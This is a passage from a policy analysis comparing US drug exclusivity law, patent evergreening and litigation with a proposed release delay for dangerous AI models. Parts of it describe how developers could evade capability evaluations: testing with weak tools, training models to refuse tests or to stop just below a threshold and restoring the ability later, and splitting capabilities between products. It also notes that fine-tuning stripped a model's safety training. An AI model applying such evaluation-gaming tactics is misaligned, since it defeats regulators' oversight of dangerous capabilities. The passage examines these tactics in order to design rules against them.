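Actavis argued that the active ingredient was the molecule that reaches the place where the drug works, and the FDA had approved that molecule decades earlier. The FDA replied that its regulation disregards only esters, plus salts and other attachments held by noncovalent bonds, in which atoms do not share electrons. The bond that holds lisdexamfetamine together is covalent but not an ester bond, so the FDA counted the whole molecule as new.

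The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, agreed with the FDA in *Actavis Elizabeth LLC v. United States Food and Drug Administration* (2010). Congress had not defined "active ingredient", and the FDA had found that even small covalent changes can alter a drug's activity in major and unpredictable ways. Actavis had evidence of exceptions, but the judges accepted a simple rule because scientists often can't tell which part of a molecule causes its effects. Actavis also warned that companies could earn repeated five-year periods by attaching new pieces to old molecules. The judges noted that Actavis had not identified a single example of this in nearly two decades.

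The FDA lost a similar dispute over fish oil. Lovaza, approved in 2004, is a mixture of omega-3 compounds that includes a form of the fatty acid EPA. Amarin's drug Vascepa contains only that form of EPA. In 2008 the FDA gave Amarin a preliminary answer that Vascepa would count as new, and on that basis asked for extra cancer studies in animals. It reversed that answer in 2009, approved Vascepa in July 2012, and formally refused the five years of exclusivity in February 2014. By then it had written a new test, under which a well-understood ingredient of an old mixture counted as previously approved.

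A judge set the refusal aside in May 2015, in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Amarin Pharmaceuticals Ireland Limited v. Food and Drug Administration*, and gave three main reasons:

- If "active ingredient" already meant the molecule without its salt or ester attachments, Congress had no reason to mention salts and esters.
- The FDA treated the whole mixture as Lovaza's active ingredient when it dealt with generic copies, and the same words in one act should normally have one meaning.
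- The act asks whether an ingredient "has been approved", but Lovaza's trials had tested only the mixture, never EPA alone.

The judge added that, under the FDA's test, a company could not know whether some old mixture would disqualify its drug until the drug was finished. The FDA granted the five years of exclusivity on 31 May 2016 (Karst, 2016, *It's Finally Here! FDA's VASCEPA Exclusivity Determination on Remand*). The five years ran from the drug's approval in 2012, so almost four had already passed.

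The U.S. Congress' *Public Law 117–9* (2021) replaced "active ingredient" in the exclusivity rules with "active moiety", as the FDA defines it in its current regulation or any successor. Citeline's *US FDA's 'Active Moiety' Approach On NCE Exclusivity Codified* reports legal experts' view that this gives the agency wide latitude to change who qualifies. The definition still does not mention mixtures, so a dispute like Amarin's could happen again.

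### Why the drug clock starts at approval

The five years start on the date of the FDA's approval letter because a company can usually begin selling then. The letter also gives generic companies a public date from which to plan.

The FDA can approve a potentially addictive drug months before the company can sell it, because the agency makes the company agree to wait until the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) decides how strictly to control the drug. The FDA approved Eisai's weight-loss drug Belviq on 27 June 2012, but the DEA did not decide until 8 May 2013. For Eisai's epilepsy drug Fycompa, the dates were 22 October 2012 and 2 January 2014. Eisai lost more than ten months of protected sales on Belviq and more than 14 on Fycompa.

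The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia rejected Eisai's request for the later dates in *Eisai, Inc. v. United States Food and Drug Administration* (2015). The judge found some merit in the company's argument but deferred to the FDA's reading of its own regulation. Two months later, Congress changed the rule so that the period starts at approval or at the DEA's decision, whichever is later. According to Koblitz's *Not So Retro* (2022), the FDA refused to recalculate Fycompa's patent extension under the new law, partly because two generic companies had already filed applications relying on the published dates.

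### Defining a covered capability

Training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model, is the easiest thing to measure. A common rule of thumb is to multiply parameters by training tokens and then by six. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. A developer knows before training whether a model will exceed the threshold. *LawAI's comments on the Draft Report* (Weil, Arnold and colleagues, 2025), a response by Institute for Law & AI staff to a Californian policy report, calls compute an excellent first filter and difficult to evade.

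But a training-compute threshold misses models that become capable in other ways. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) gives the example of "reasoning" models, which do more computation while answering. Caputo wrote when developers were reportedly seeing smaller gains from larger training runs, but the objection holds even if larger runs still help. A developer could train a model just below the threshold and let it work longer on each answer, or distil it from a larger model. California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, closes part of this gap by counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards its threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

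An evaluation threshold would cover any model that reached a set score on a test of dangerous ability, however the developer had trained it. Weil and colleagues consider such tests closer to the actual risk, though harder to define and measure. Whether a model is covered can depend on the scoring rule. On the 32-step simulated network attack, a threshold of 20 steps completed on average would have excluded Kimi K3, but a threshold of completing the whole attack once would have included it.

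A developer could stay below such a threshold by testing the model with poor tools or too few attempts, or by training it to refuse the test's questions. It could also remove hacking material from the training data, as Moonshot did, which may make the model safer. To tell these cases apart, an evaluator would have to fine-tune the model and see whether the ability came back. Toh and Jain propose a similar check on whether safeguards survive hostile fine-tuning.

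A law could instead list abilities, such as breaking into a well-defended network without human help. The public can see from a list what the delay is for, but a list leaves out any danger its drafters did not foresee. Each item also needs a test. OpenAI's June 2026 proposal for a federal law covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and AI that speeds up its own development. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, objects that there is no agreed way to measure any of these and that the proposal never defines "severe risk". A developer could also split a listed ability between a model and a separate software tool, so that neither had it alone.

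Comparing a new model with the best public model is the closest equivalent to the novelty test for drugs. The delay would apply only to a model that could do something dangerous that no public model could do. This standard would rise as the technology improved, and a developer would not have to wait if an equivalent model was already public. But once one model with a dangerous capability was public, every later model with the same capability would be exempt, even if the first was a foreign release that the law could not stop.

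Developers could also avoid the delay by improving models in small steps. Suppose it covers models that score at least 10 percent above the best public one. A developer could release five models, each scoring 8 percent higher than the last, and end up 47 percent higher without waiting. A fixed baseline, reset once a year, would prevent this. The law would also have to specify whether a hosted model is assessed with or without its safeguards, since Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were the same model with different safeguards.

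Weil and colleagues recommend combining compute with capability tests. For a release delay, a compute threshold could determine which models are tested, and the test results could determine which are delayed. The regulator would also need the power to include a model below the threshold based on other evidence, as the European Commission can under the AI Act.

Any of these definitions would age quickly. Weil and colleagues note that the final draft of SB 1047, an earlier Californian bill, allowed its terms to be adjusted only for inflation. They suggest regular reviews by a named and competent body, within limits set by the legislature, such as confining updates to the most advanced models in some field or to those that substantially increase a stated harm. The 2021 drug law also leaves the definition to an agency, but it sets no schedule for review.

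### Five starting points for one model

Larkspur is a hypothetical model whose developer must wait six months before offering it to the public. Selected defenders get access on 12 April 2027. The table shows when the delay would end under five possible rules, and how long defenders would have the model before everyone else.

| Event that starts the clock | Date in 2027 | Delay ends | Defenders' head start |
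|---|---|---|---|
| End of training | 11 January | 11 July | 90 days |
| First internal use | 25 January | 25 July | 104 days |
| Notice to government | 15 February | 15 August | 125 days |
| Completed evaluation | 29 March | 29 September | 170 days |
| First restricted access | 12 April | 12 October | 183 days |

The same six-month rule can give defenders three to six months. With Commey's starting values, their chance of finishing in time is 42 percent with 90 days and 60 percent with 183 days.

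The end of training is a poor point to start the clock because developers train models in stages, and only the developer knows when training stopped. It could call an early version finished and keep improving it while the clock ran. First internal use has similar problems, since staff often try unfinished versions. Under either rule, a developer could keep Larkspur to itself until July and then release it to everyone at once, giving defenders no head start.

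Notice to the government creates a dated record, but the developer chooses when to send it. The law could require the notice to identify the exact weights, and require a new one if the developer makes the model substantially more capable.

A completed evaluation is the closest equivalent of drug approval, and a published letter could fix the date. But a slow evaluator would prolong the wait. If testing Larkspur took until September 2027, a six-month delay would last until March 2028. OpenAI's proposal, which has a compulsory evaluation but no waiting period, would let a developer release its model if CAISI missed a deadline. Khan observes that this would make the requirement only as strong as CAISI's capacity to keep up. Under a fixed delay, a missed deadline could instead start the clock.

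First restricted access is the best starting point because defenders can begin work that day. A developer could try to start the clock early by admitting one friendly customer, so the law should require access for a minimum number of government-approved defenders. It could also follow Congress's correction after Eisai's case and start the clock at the later of two events, the completed evaluation or the first qualifying access. For Larkspur, that would be 12 April. Eisai wanted a later start to protect more of its sales, whereas an AI developer would usually want an earlier one.

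### Rivals, fine-tuned models and distilled copies

A second developer may reach the same capability while the first is still waiting to release its model. Suppose a rival gives defenders a model equivalent to Larkspur on 12 September 2027. If each model has its own clock, the rival must wait until 12 March 2028. If one clock covers the capability, as the five-year drug clock covers the active moiety, both developers may release on 12 October 2027. A shared clock makes more sense if defenders have already used Larkspur to find the weaknesses that the rival's model could exploit. But two models with the same score may find different flaws, so regulators would have to decide when two capabilities are the same.

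Models made from Larkspur raise a similar question. Drug law sorts most derivatives by chemical structure, but Congress allowed one exception in 2007. When a drug is a mixture of two mirror-image molecules, a new drug made from only one of them can earn its own five years of exclusivity. The Congressional Research Service explains that the new drug must have a different use and rely on different studies.

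The size of a change to an AI model is a poor guide to its effect. Cheap fine-tuning was enough to remove Llama 2's safety training, while a much larger change might only improve a model's Portuguese. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines nevertheless use size. A company that modifies someone else's model generally takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute. This threshold limits paperwork for small changes, but a release delay based on it would miss dangerous changes that use little compute. Weil and colleagues accept that similar models can share one set of paperwork, but say that rules against particular risks may have to extend to derivatives and distilled models.

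A derivative of Larkspur could inherit the original's end date unless tests showed that it had gained a new covered capability:

- A compressed copy, finished in June, could come out on 12 October with the original.
- A smaller distilled model that kept the dangerous ability would also wait until 12 October. One that had lost it could come out at once, if the developer released it only as a hosted model or if fine-tuning could not restore the ability.
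- A version fine-tuned to attack industrial control systems, which Larkspur could not do, would start a new six months when defenders got access to it.

Restarting the clock for every version would also delay repairs. A new six-month wait would have kept the repaired version of Fable 5 from the public until the end of 2026. But exempting derivatives from the delay would let a developer release a nearly identical model on the first day.

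Outsiders may not be able to prove which model a derivative came from. Toh and Jain note that attribution weakens each time someone modifies and re-uploads a model. A regulator could instead show that the delay applied by testing the derivative's abilities.

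## Evergreening, and how an AI delay could be stretched or avoided

Evergreening means prolonging a drug's protection with later patents, new versions or added exclusivities. Drug companies do it because they earn more for every extra month without generics. An AI developer would want to prolong a release delay only if it earned more from restricted access during the delay than from a public launch. Otherwise it would try to avoid the delay.

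### How companies prolong a drug's protection

A drug's main patent covers its active ingredient, and secondary patents cover other features, such as the coating, the dose or a new use. The company lists its patents in the Orange Book, a public FDA register, and a generic company must either challenge each listed patent or wait for it to expire. *Patent Term Extensions and the Last Man Standing* describes a company that put an existing pill inside a capsule that had no medical effect. When courts rule on secondary patents, the generic company wins 68 percent of the time, but a challenge can take years.

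A company can also add exclusivities to a drug already on sale. The three-year exclusivity for new clinical trials covers only the change that the trials supported, such as a new use, so the FDA may still approve generics for the older uses. The six-month extension for a study in children applies to whichever patent or exclusivity expires last. Gleevec, a leukaemia drug, had American sales of $2.5 billion in the year before its first generic, according to *Estimating Costs of Market Exclusivity Extensions For 4 Top-Selling Prescription Drugs* (2025). At that rate, six months would bring in almost $1.3 billion.

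Drugs that serve fewer than 200,000 patients can get the seven-year exclusivity for rare diseases. Companies have learned to divide a drug's patients into groups small enough to qualify. In 2015, seven of the ten highest-revenue drugs had a rare-disease designation.

Halvorin, the invented drug whose first American generic was due on 3 February 2034, shows how these methods work together. Its maker studies it in children, which extends the five years of data exclusivity to 3 August 2032. The generic company therefore has to file six months later than it would have, and its copy arrives on 3 August 2034. Meanwhile, the maker develops a tablet taken once a week instead of daily. It applies for a patent on the weekly tablet on 3 June 2031, which runs until 3 June 2051. The FDA approves the tablet on 3 February 2033, with three years of exclusivity.

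The company now has 18 months to move patients to the weekly tablet. The generic, when it arrives, will be a copy of the daily tablet, and a pharmacist generally can't substitute it when the prescription is for the weekly one. Critics call this "product hopping".

### Copaxone

Teva's Copaxone, an injection for multiple sclerosis, went through a real switch of this kind:

- 20 December 1996: the FDA approves Copaxone as a daily injection.
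- January 2014: the FDA approves a version with twice the concentration, which patients inject three times a week.
- 24 May 2014: the key patent on the daily version expires.
- June 2015: the first generic of the daily version goes on sale, 13 months after that expiry.
- December 2015: Teva's internal documents conclude that more than three-quarters of patients have moved to the new version.
- October 2017: a generic of the new version goes on sale.

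Patel and Kesselheim (2022) report in *The $5 Billion Hop* that Teva raised the price of daily Copaxone and marketed the new version directly to doctors and patients. They question whether doubling the concentration deserved new patents, but accept that fewer injections made the drug more convenient. Copaxone's American sales were $3.1 billion in the year before the first generic, or about $260 million a month. The first generic copied the daily version, which most patients were giving up, so the 13 months understate how long Teva kept its market.

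The maker of Humira, a biological drug for arthritis and other immune diseases, relied more on the number of its patents. The drug's main patent expired at the end of 2016, but the first American biosimilar did not go on sale until January 2023. Humira had 132 secondary patents, and in 2022 a federal appeals court held that they did not amount to an antitrust violation.

### Counting patents and measuring delay

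Law professor Robin Feldman's *May your drug price be evergreen* (2018) is the best-known evidence that evergreening is common. Feldman examined every drug on the American market between 2005 and 2015 and recorded each patent or exclusivity that a company added. Of the drugs that gained new patents, 78 percent were already on sale.

Feldman's later study, *Patent Term Extensions and the Last Man Standing*, measured how long drugs stayed protected. It covered 236 drugs that had been on the market for at least ten years and had each cost two public health programmes, Medicare and Medicaid, at least $10 million in 2019. Feldman divided each drug's protected life into two parts. The first ran from approval until the main patent expired, including any extension under the 1984 act, and the second ran from then until the last patent or exclusivity expired.

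| | Drugs with a patent extension (139) | Drugs without one (97) |
|---|---|---|
| Average protection from the main patent | 11.3 years | 17.1 years |
| Share with later protection | 91 percent | 51 percent |
| Average later protection, where there was any | 7.8 years | 5.5 years |
| Average total | 18.4 years | 19.7 years |

Protection for the drugs with extensions lasted, on average, over four years beyond the 14-year limit on extended patents. In 81 percent of the cases with later protection, the last protection to expire was a patent. In 1984, a House committee had refused to let companies extend secondary patents because it wanted to avoid several extensions for essentially the same drug. Companies got a similar result by adding new patents. Feldman puts the cost to society at $53.6 billion if generics would have been 31 percent cheaper, and $164.1 billion if 95 percent cheaper.

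Both figures assume that no generic could enter before the last protection expired, an assumption that defenders of the industry dispute. *Pharmaceutical “Nominal Patent Life” Versus “Effective Patent Life,” Revisited* (University of Akron, 2024) distinguishes the date when a drug's last patent expires from the time the drug actually spends without competition. According to *Policymakers Are Falling for a Drug-Pricing Myth* (IPWatchdog, 2026), an opinion article that takes the industry's side, generics usually arrive 12 to 14 years after approval, and this has not changed over several decades. *Landslide* (2025), a magazine for patent lawyers, gives the example of the cholesterol drug Lipitor, which was the best-selling drug of all time when its main patents expired in 2011. Generics then entered the market, and its price fell quickly.

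Independent work supports much of this reply. Durvasula and Ouellette, in *Beyond the Pharmaceutical Patent Arms Race*, studied drugs with new active ingredients that the FDA approved between 1985 and 2014. The median number of patents per drug rose from one in 1990 to seven in 2014. But the average time from a drug's approval to the approval of its first generic stayed at roughly 12 years, because generic companies challenged more patents. The lung drug Esbriet had 20 patents, which would have protected it for nearly 19 years. Feldman's method would count that full period, although a generic went on sale after eight years.

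Drugs vary widely around the average. In Durvasula and Ouellette's data, 60 drugs had more than 20 years without a generic and 121 had less than seven. Their measure treats the first generic of any version of a drug as competition for all versions. By that measure, Copaxone's exclusivity ended in 2015, when most patients were moving to a version that no generic company could yet supply. *Modification patents across multiple NDAs in pharmaceutical protections* (2026) instead treats every approved product with the same active ingredient as a version of one drug, which is a better way to look for such switches.

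A stable average doesn't prove that the extra patents are harmless, either. Gupta (2023) found in *One product, many patents* that multiple patents on a product substantially delay its generics while adding very little to the development of new drugs. The average could still have stayed stable if generic companies became more willing to sue over the same period, because exclusivity would then have shortened without the extra patents.

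The industry also argues that later versions help patients, for example by making a medicine easier to take regularly (*Impact of evergreening on patients and health insurance*, 2012). Copaxone's new version spared patients several injections a week, but Durvasula and Ouellette found no sign that drugs with more patents were better for patients or had cost more to develop. Owners let nearly half of all listed patents lapse early, although a large company pays only $14,470 in total to keep one in force for its full term. Evergreening therefore seems to extend exclusivity by years for some valuable drugs, but for the rest it mostly adds legal costs.

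### When an AI developer gains from waiting

The law would determine whether an AI developer could sell only to approved customers or to nobody during a delay before public hosted access.

Larkspur, the hypothetical model with a six-month delay, illustrates both cases. Suppose 200 approved organisations would each pay $1 million a month for restricted access, for a total of $200 million a month. A public launch would bring in $150 million a month, because ordinary customers pay much less and the approved organisations would switch to the public price. The table gives the developer's revenue in the first year after selected defenders get access.

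| | Six-month delay | One-year delay | Effect of the longer delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer may sell restricted access | $2.1 billion | $2.4 billion | Gains $300 million |
| Developer may sell nothing during the delay | $900 million | $0 | Loses $900 million |

If R is the monthly revenue from restricted access and P the monthly revenue from a public launch, each extra month of delay changes the developer's revenue by R − P. With 200 approved customers, the developer breaks even if each pays $750,000 a month. With only 20, about the number that officials approved for GPT-5.6, it would earn $20 million a month at the original price, $130 million less than from a public launch. A developer allowed to sell restricted access will therefore want a longer delay only if it has enough customers who will pay much more than the public would.

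The developer would also need protection from rivals. If restricted access is more profitable, it can keep Larkspur off public sale without any law. A legal delay adds to its profit by stopping competitors from offering the same capability to everyone, much as exclusivity holds back generics. That benefit would probably be short. Downloadable models matched the best closed models' hacking ability after four to seven months in the 2026 tests, and few organisations would keep paying $1 million a month once they could run an equivalent themselves. If restricted revenue then fell to $50 million a month, each further month of delay would cost the developer $100 million. Within months, the developer could go from asking for a longer delay to asking for an early end to it.

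So far, developers have mostly behaved as if waiting costs them money. OpenAI, for example, objected to government approval of its customers. Developers might behave differently if restricted access became a large business.

A narrower delay would reduce the incentive to avoid it. Suppose $135 million of Larkspur's $150 million in monthly public revenue would come from ordinary work that a version with strong safeguards could do. If the law delayed only the hacking ability, a developer with no restricted sales would lose $15 million a month instead of $150 million. Anthropic already sells Fable and Mythos in this way.

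### Stretching the delay

A developer that profits from the delay could try to restart it with a new version. Suppose that on 1 September 2027 selected defenders get Larkspur 1.1, which can also attack industrial control systems. If the new version restarted the delay for all developers, a rival with a model equal to the original Larkspur would have to wait until 1 March 2028 instead of 12 October 2027. A third version in January would postpone the date again.

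Drug law's rule of one five-year period per active ingredient would carry over well to AI. Under it, the original capability would open to every developer on 12 October, and only the ability to attack control systems would wait longer. The rule would not stop a developer from moving its approved customers to version 1.1 before October, as Teva did with Copaxone patients, but the rival could still sell the original capability to everyone else.

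The developer could also start the clock late by dragging out its evaluation. Under American patent law, a company that did not pursue FDA approval diligently can lose part of its patent extension. According to *Patent Term Extensions and the Last Man Standing*, this has happened only once, and the company itself volunteered that it had not been diligent. Regulators evaluating an AI model would find it hard to tell deliberate slowness from careful testing, so a fixed deadline for each stage would work better than a duty to be diligent.

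Paediatric exclusivity would be a poor model for rewarding safety research. If Larkspur's developer could sell restricted access, an extra month of delay earned by a safety study would be worth $50 million, so it would have reason to run the study even if the results were useless. If it could sell nothing, the extra month would cost it $150 million and it would refuse. The law would then have to offer it a shorter delay instead, which would take time from the defenders the delay is meant to help.

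A cap on total protection is the most general remedy. The EU's 11-year limit covers its data and market protection but not patents, and the American 14-year limit covers only extended patents. Feldman proposes letting a company enforce just one patent or exclusivity per drug, perhaps in return for a longer guaranteed term. She also proposes protecting generic companies from patent suits starting, say, 20 years after a drug's approval.

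Robert Armitage, a former general counsel of the drug company Eli Lilly, and Alfred Engelberg, who negotiated for the generic companies in 1984, now favour a single period of exclusivity. A 2013 bill, with 95 sponsors split almost evenly between the parties, would have given certain drugs 15 years of exclusivity if their makers gave up the right to enforce their patents against generics afterwards. The law professor Scott Hemphill objected that companies would join only if they expected less than 15 years from their patents, which would make the period "a floor, not a ceiling". Durvasula and Ouellette would still keep such a system voluntary, partly because forcing companies to give up patents would violate TRIPS.

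An AI law could make one capped period compulsory from the start, because developers have no comparable patent right to keep models off the market. But the cap would have to cover every kind of government hold, including reviews, requests and export-control orders like those of 2026. If a six-month cap covered only the statutory delay, officials could add months through these other holds, as drug companies did with secondary patents.

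### Escaping the delay

A developer that loses money by waiting would try to keep its model outside the law's scope. To prevent that, the law would need to set a minimum delay rather than a cap. It could, for example, ban public release until selected defenders have had the capability for a set number of days.

Developers could avoid the delay by calling new models minor updates. Leading laboratories released frontier models about every 49 days in 2026, so if every version needed its own six-month wait, a developer would have three or four models waiting at any time and a strong reason to use that label. A drug company needs FDA approval to replace a tablet with a new one, but the provider of a hosted model can replace it overnight and keep the name. Allowing one period per active ingredient would not catch this, because that rule stops companies from getting extra protection for small changes,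 and here the developer wants its changes to count as small. A fixed baseline for comparison would help here too, provided the regulator tests the model customers are using as well as the one the developer submitted.

A developer could also split a capability between products. One Larkspur product might find flaws in software while another wrote working code from a description of a flaw. Each could pass its own test, and a customer could connect them in an afternoon. Drug companies do something similar when they divide patients into groups of fewer than 200,000, and the obvious remedy in both cases is to assess the parts together. For AI this would work when one company sells both parts, because the regulator could test them as a customer would use them, but nobody could test every combination with other companies' tools.

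Releasing just under a threshold is harder to prevent. If a model that completes 20 steps of a simulated attack must wait, the developer can train it to stop at 19 and restore the missing ability in a later update. Drug law offers little help, since companies still plan around the 200,000-patient limit for orphan drugs. A regulator could retest a hosted model a few weeks after launch and order the provider to withdraw it if the ability had returned. A developer can't withdraw weights it has already published, so a law would need a wider safety margin below the threshold for open-weight models.

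Finally, a developer could avoid the delay by launching abroad first. Drug companies cannot do this because the FDA controls the American market. But if an AI developer opened Larkspur only to customers in a country without a delay, everyone would be exposed, since attackers could buy access through intermediaries and use it against American systems. The law would therefore have to forbid the developer and its affiliates from releasing the model anywhere until the delay ended. The United States could enforce this rule against companies with American staff, computers or customers. Companies that had waited could still lose customers to a foreign developer without such ties.

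## Lawsuits, settlements and constitutional limits

Lawsuits help determine how long a drug is sold without generic competition. Under the US Hatch-Waxman Act of 1984, the original company can delay a generic just by suing its maker in time, and the first generic company to challenge a patent gets six months without competition from most other generics. With an AI release delay, most lawsuits would instead be brought by developers or their customers against the government, and many delays would end before a court reached a final decision.

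### A generic company's patent challenge

Instead of waiting for a patent listed in the Orange Book to expire, a generic company can challenge it in these steps:

1. The generic company files its application with the challenge, at the earliest four years after the FDA approved a drug with a new active ingredient.
2. It notifies the original company and the owner of the patent.
3. They have 45 days to sue. The law treats the application itself as an infringement, so a court can hear the case before the generic company has sold anything.
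4. If they sue in time, the FDA may not give the generic final approval for 30 months, unless the generic company wins sooner.

The original company gets this 30-month stay without persuading a judge that its patent is strong. The FDA also doesn't check whether a listed patent belongs in the Orange Book.

Suppose Halvorin, the invented drug approved on 3 February 2027, has a second listed patent, covering its coating, that expires on 3 June 2040. A generic company accepts that it must wait for the main patent to expire on 3 June 2033, but it challenges the coating patent. It files its application on 3 February 2031, and the FDA finishes its review two years later. If Halvorin's maker does not sue, the generic goes on sale on 3 June 2033. If the maker sues, the generic may have to wait until 3 August 2034, because a suit brought in the drug's fifth year extends the stay to seven and a half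 years after the original's approval.

The original company's expected gain from suing is

m·T + p·V − c.

Here m is the extra profit the company makes each month without a generic, T is the number of months the stay adds, p is the company's chance of winning, V is the value of winning and c is the cost of the lawsuit. Suppose Halvorin earns $50 million a month without a generic and $15 million with one, so m is $35 million. A suit that costs $10 million and adds 14 months is then worth $480 million even if p is zero, so an automatic stay rewards filing a suit whatever its merit.

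Brand-name drug companies used to obtain several stays by listing new patents while the first lawsuit was pending. In a 2002 study, the FTC found eight drugs whose makers had done this, which delayed generics by another 4 to 40 months. Generic companies won 73 percent of the patent cases that courts decided. In 2003, Congress generally limited brand-name companies to one stay per generic application.

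One argument for having some stay is that, without one, a generic company could start selling before the court ruled and then owe ruinous damages if it lost. The same FTC study found that trial courts took just over 25 months on average to decide.

### The 180-day reward and payments to wait

A successful challenge helps every generic company, but the first challenger pays for the lawsuit. The 1984 act therefore gives the first company to file a challenge 180 days during which the FDA may not approve later challengers' generics. The price usually stays fairly high during that period, and the first challenger may make much of its profit then. The original company can still sell its own drug under a generic name. The Congressional Research Service notes that these "authorized generics" may lower prices but may also discourage independent companies from challenging patents.

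The two companies can often make more money by settling than by competing. Suppose the case over Halvorin's coating patent is still undecided when the stay ends in August 2034, with 70 months left on the patent, and the generic company has a 70 percent chance of winning. If it wins, it will earn $12 million a month and Halvorin's maker will lose $35 million a month. The generic company's expected gain is 0.7 × 12 × 70, or $588 million, and the expected loss for Halvorin's maker is 0.7 × 35 × 70, or about $1.7 billion. Both companies are better off if Halvorin's maker pays the generic company any amount between those figures to wait until 2040. Patients and insurers then keep paying the higher price.

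This calculation assumes a single challenger, though others could bring their own cases. But the 180-day exclusivity period normally starts only when the first challenger begins selling, so paying that company to wait can also delay the others. In 2003 Congress added rules under which a first challenger can forfeit its exclusivity, but they do not cover every such settlement.

In a "reverse payment" settlement, the patent owner pays the company it has accused of infringement. In 2010 the FTC estimated that these settlements cost American consumers $3.5 billion a year. On average, they kept generic drugs off the market nearly 17 months longer than settlements without a payment.

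The FTC took one such settlement to the Supreme Court in *FTC v. Actavis* (2013). Solvay sold AndroGel, a testosterone gel. Actavis had challenged Solvay's patent and already had FDA approval for a generic, but in 2006 it agreed not to sell the generic until August 2015, 65 months before the patent expired. The FTC alleged that Solvay paid Actavis $19 million to $30 million a year for nine years. The companies said the money was for services, such as promoting AndroGel to doctors.

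A lower court had held that a settlement was lawful if it kept the generic out no longer than the patent would have. The Supreme Court rejected that test by five votes to three, reasoning that a large, unexplained payment suggests that the patent owner doubts its patent would survive a trial. It also declined the FTC's request to presume such payments illegal. Courts must therefore weigh each settlement's effects on competition, which makes these cases slow. The FTC's suit over AndroGel ended in settlements in 2019, ten years after it began.

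Settlements that might include a payment fell from 40 in fiscal year 2012 to 14 in 2015, according to the FTC. Some companies switched to less visible forms of payment, such as a promise not to sell an authorized generic during the challenger's 180 days. A federal appeals court ruled in 2015 that such a promise could also break competition law.

### Refusing to supply samples

A generic company needs samples of the original drug to show that its copy is bioequivalent. Some makers of original drugs have refused to sell samples, which can stop a generic before any patent dispute begins. The maker of Daraprim, a drug for a parasitic infection, raised the price to $750 a pill in 2015 and restricted distribution so that generic companies could not easily buy it. In 2022 a federal judge found that the restrictions had illegally delayed competition and ordered the company's founder, Martin Shkreli,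 to pay $64.6 million.

The CREATES Act of 2019 gave generic companies a quicker remedy. They can sue for samples if the original company does not provide enough on reasonable commercial terms, usually within 31 days of a request. The court can also award the generic company up to the original company's revenue from the drug during the delay, so refusing is no longer automatically profitable. An AI law could similarly penalize a developer that formally admits selected defenders but gives them too little access to test anything.

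### Automatic stays in an AI law

Suppose an AI law extended the delay whenever anyone filed a safety objection. A rival that would lose $20 million a month once Larkspur, the hypothetical model from earlier sections, went on sale could spend $1 million on a weak objection and come out $59 million ahead if the objection delayed the sale by three months. The opposite rule, under which a developer's lawsuit automatically suspended the delay, would be no better, because a developer losing $150 million a month would sue on the first day.

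A lawsuit should leave the delay's end date unchanged unless a judge orders otherwise after an initial review of the merits. With a six-month delay, that early order would usually decide the case in practice, since a final judgment could take years. Courts would need a short deadline and their own technical advice. The law could also require AI companies to report any settlement that affects a release date, as drug companies have had to report theirs since 2003. Otherwise, a developer that earns more from restricted access could pay a rival not to seek an early release.

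### Trade secrets and a forced release

When a drug's data exclusivity ends, the regulator uses the first company's trial data to approve its rivals' copies. An AI law that fully copied this arrangement would force the developer to publish its model weights when the delay ended. The developer could then argue that the government had taken its private property for public use, which requires compensation under the Fifth Amendment.

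In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can count as private property. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency test data on its pesticides. If Monsanto had submitted the data while the law promised secrecy, the agency could not use them to approve a competitor's product without compensation. Monsanto had no claim to compensation for data it submitted under later rules that openly allowed this use.

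*Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002) went further, striking down a Massachusetts law that required tobacco companies to report the ingredients of each brand and allowed the state to publish them. *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause* (Musser, 2026) describes it as the only case in which a court struck down a whole statute for taking trade secrets without compensation. The two judges in the majority gave different reasons. One thought that publication completely destroyed the property, which is a taking in itself. The other thought that this rule applied only to land, but that the law still failed a looser test, which weighs the loss of value, the investor's reasonable expectations and the character of the government's action.

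A developer forced to release its weights would have a strong claim under the first judge's reasoning. Musser notes that trade secrecy is often the only legal protection AI companies have, because weights come from a mathematical process with no human author and so probably can't be copyrighted. The government could answer that the developer would still have a business, since companies such as Moonshot publish their weights and also sell hosted access.

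Following *Monsanto*, Congress could lower the risk by telling developers before they apply that their weights will become public, and by sending compensation disputes to arbitration, as the pesticide law did. Some scholars doubt that a government can make a company give up its property in return for a licence. A law that permits release at the end of the delay, but does not require it, avoids the problem.

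The delay itself is a weaker basis for a takings claim, because the developer keeps its secret and can sell the model later. In *Tahoe-Sierra* (2002), the Supreme Court refused to treat a 32-month ban on building as an automatic taking. That case concerned land, and a model can lose much more of its value in 32 months than a building plot can. A court that weighed the circumstances could therefore still find that a long AI delay was a taking.

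### Whether publishing a model is speech

A developer could also argue that the delay violates the First Amendment's protection of speech. EFF, an American digital-rights group, made this argument against the June directive. In the 1990s it supported challenges to export controls on encryption software, and some courts agreed that source code can express ideas. EFF says restricting AI models raises the same concerns, though it accepts that real cybersecurity risks may justify limited rules.

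The reply is that the government may regulate what software does. In the Third Circuit's *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026), a company challenged a state law against distributing files for 3D-printed guns to anyone without a manufacturer's licence. The court held that the First Amendment can cover code, but not purely functional code. Under the ruling, whoever claims protection must show that the regulated use communicates ideas, and judges should consider the type of code, who is communicating with whom, and for what purpose.

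The court did not decide whether the gun files were speech, because the company's complaint had not explained what each file did. In April, it refused to rehear the case, as Knapp (2026) reports in *Third Circuit won’t revisit ruling upholding New Jersey ghost gun file restrictions*. The company then asked the Supreme Court to consider when the First Amendment covers code, according to The Firearm Blog's *Defense Distributed Takes New Jersey 3D-Printing Case to Supreme Court*.

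Model weights look more functional than source code. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that they work mainly as instructions to a machine. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, agree about weights but think that human-written training algorithms are probably protected. They compare weights to object code, the machine-readable form of a program, and say that an appeals court refused to protect object code in the encryption case *Bernstein*. But the Third Circuit points out that *Bernstein* expressed no opinion on object code, and that another appeals court presumed object code is protected when programmers use it to communicate with each other. A researcher who publishes weights so that others can study them would have a better First Amendment claim than a company distributing a hacking tool.

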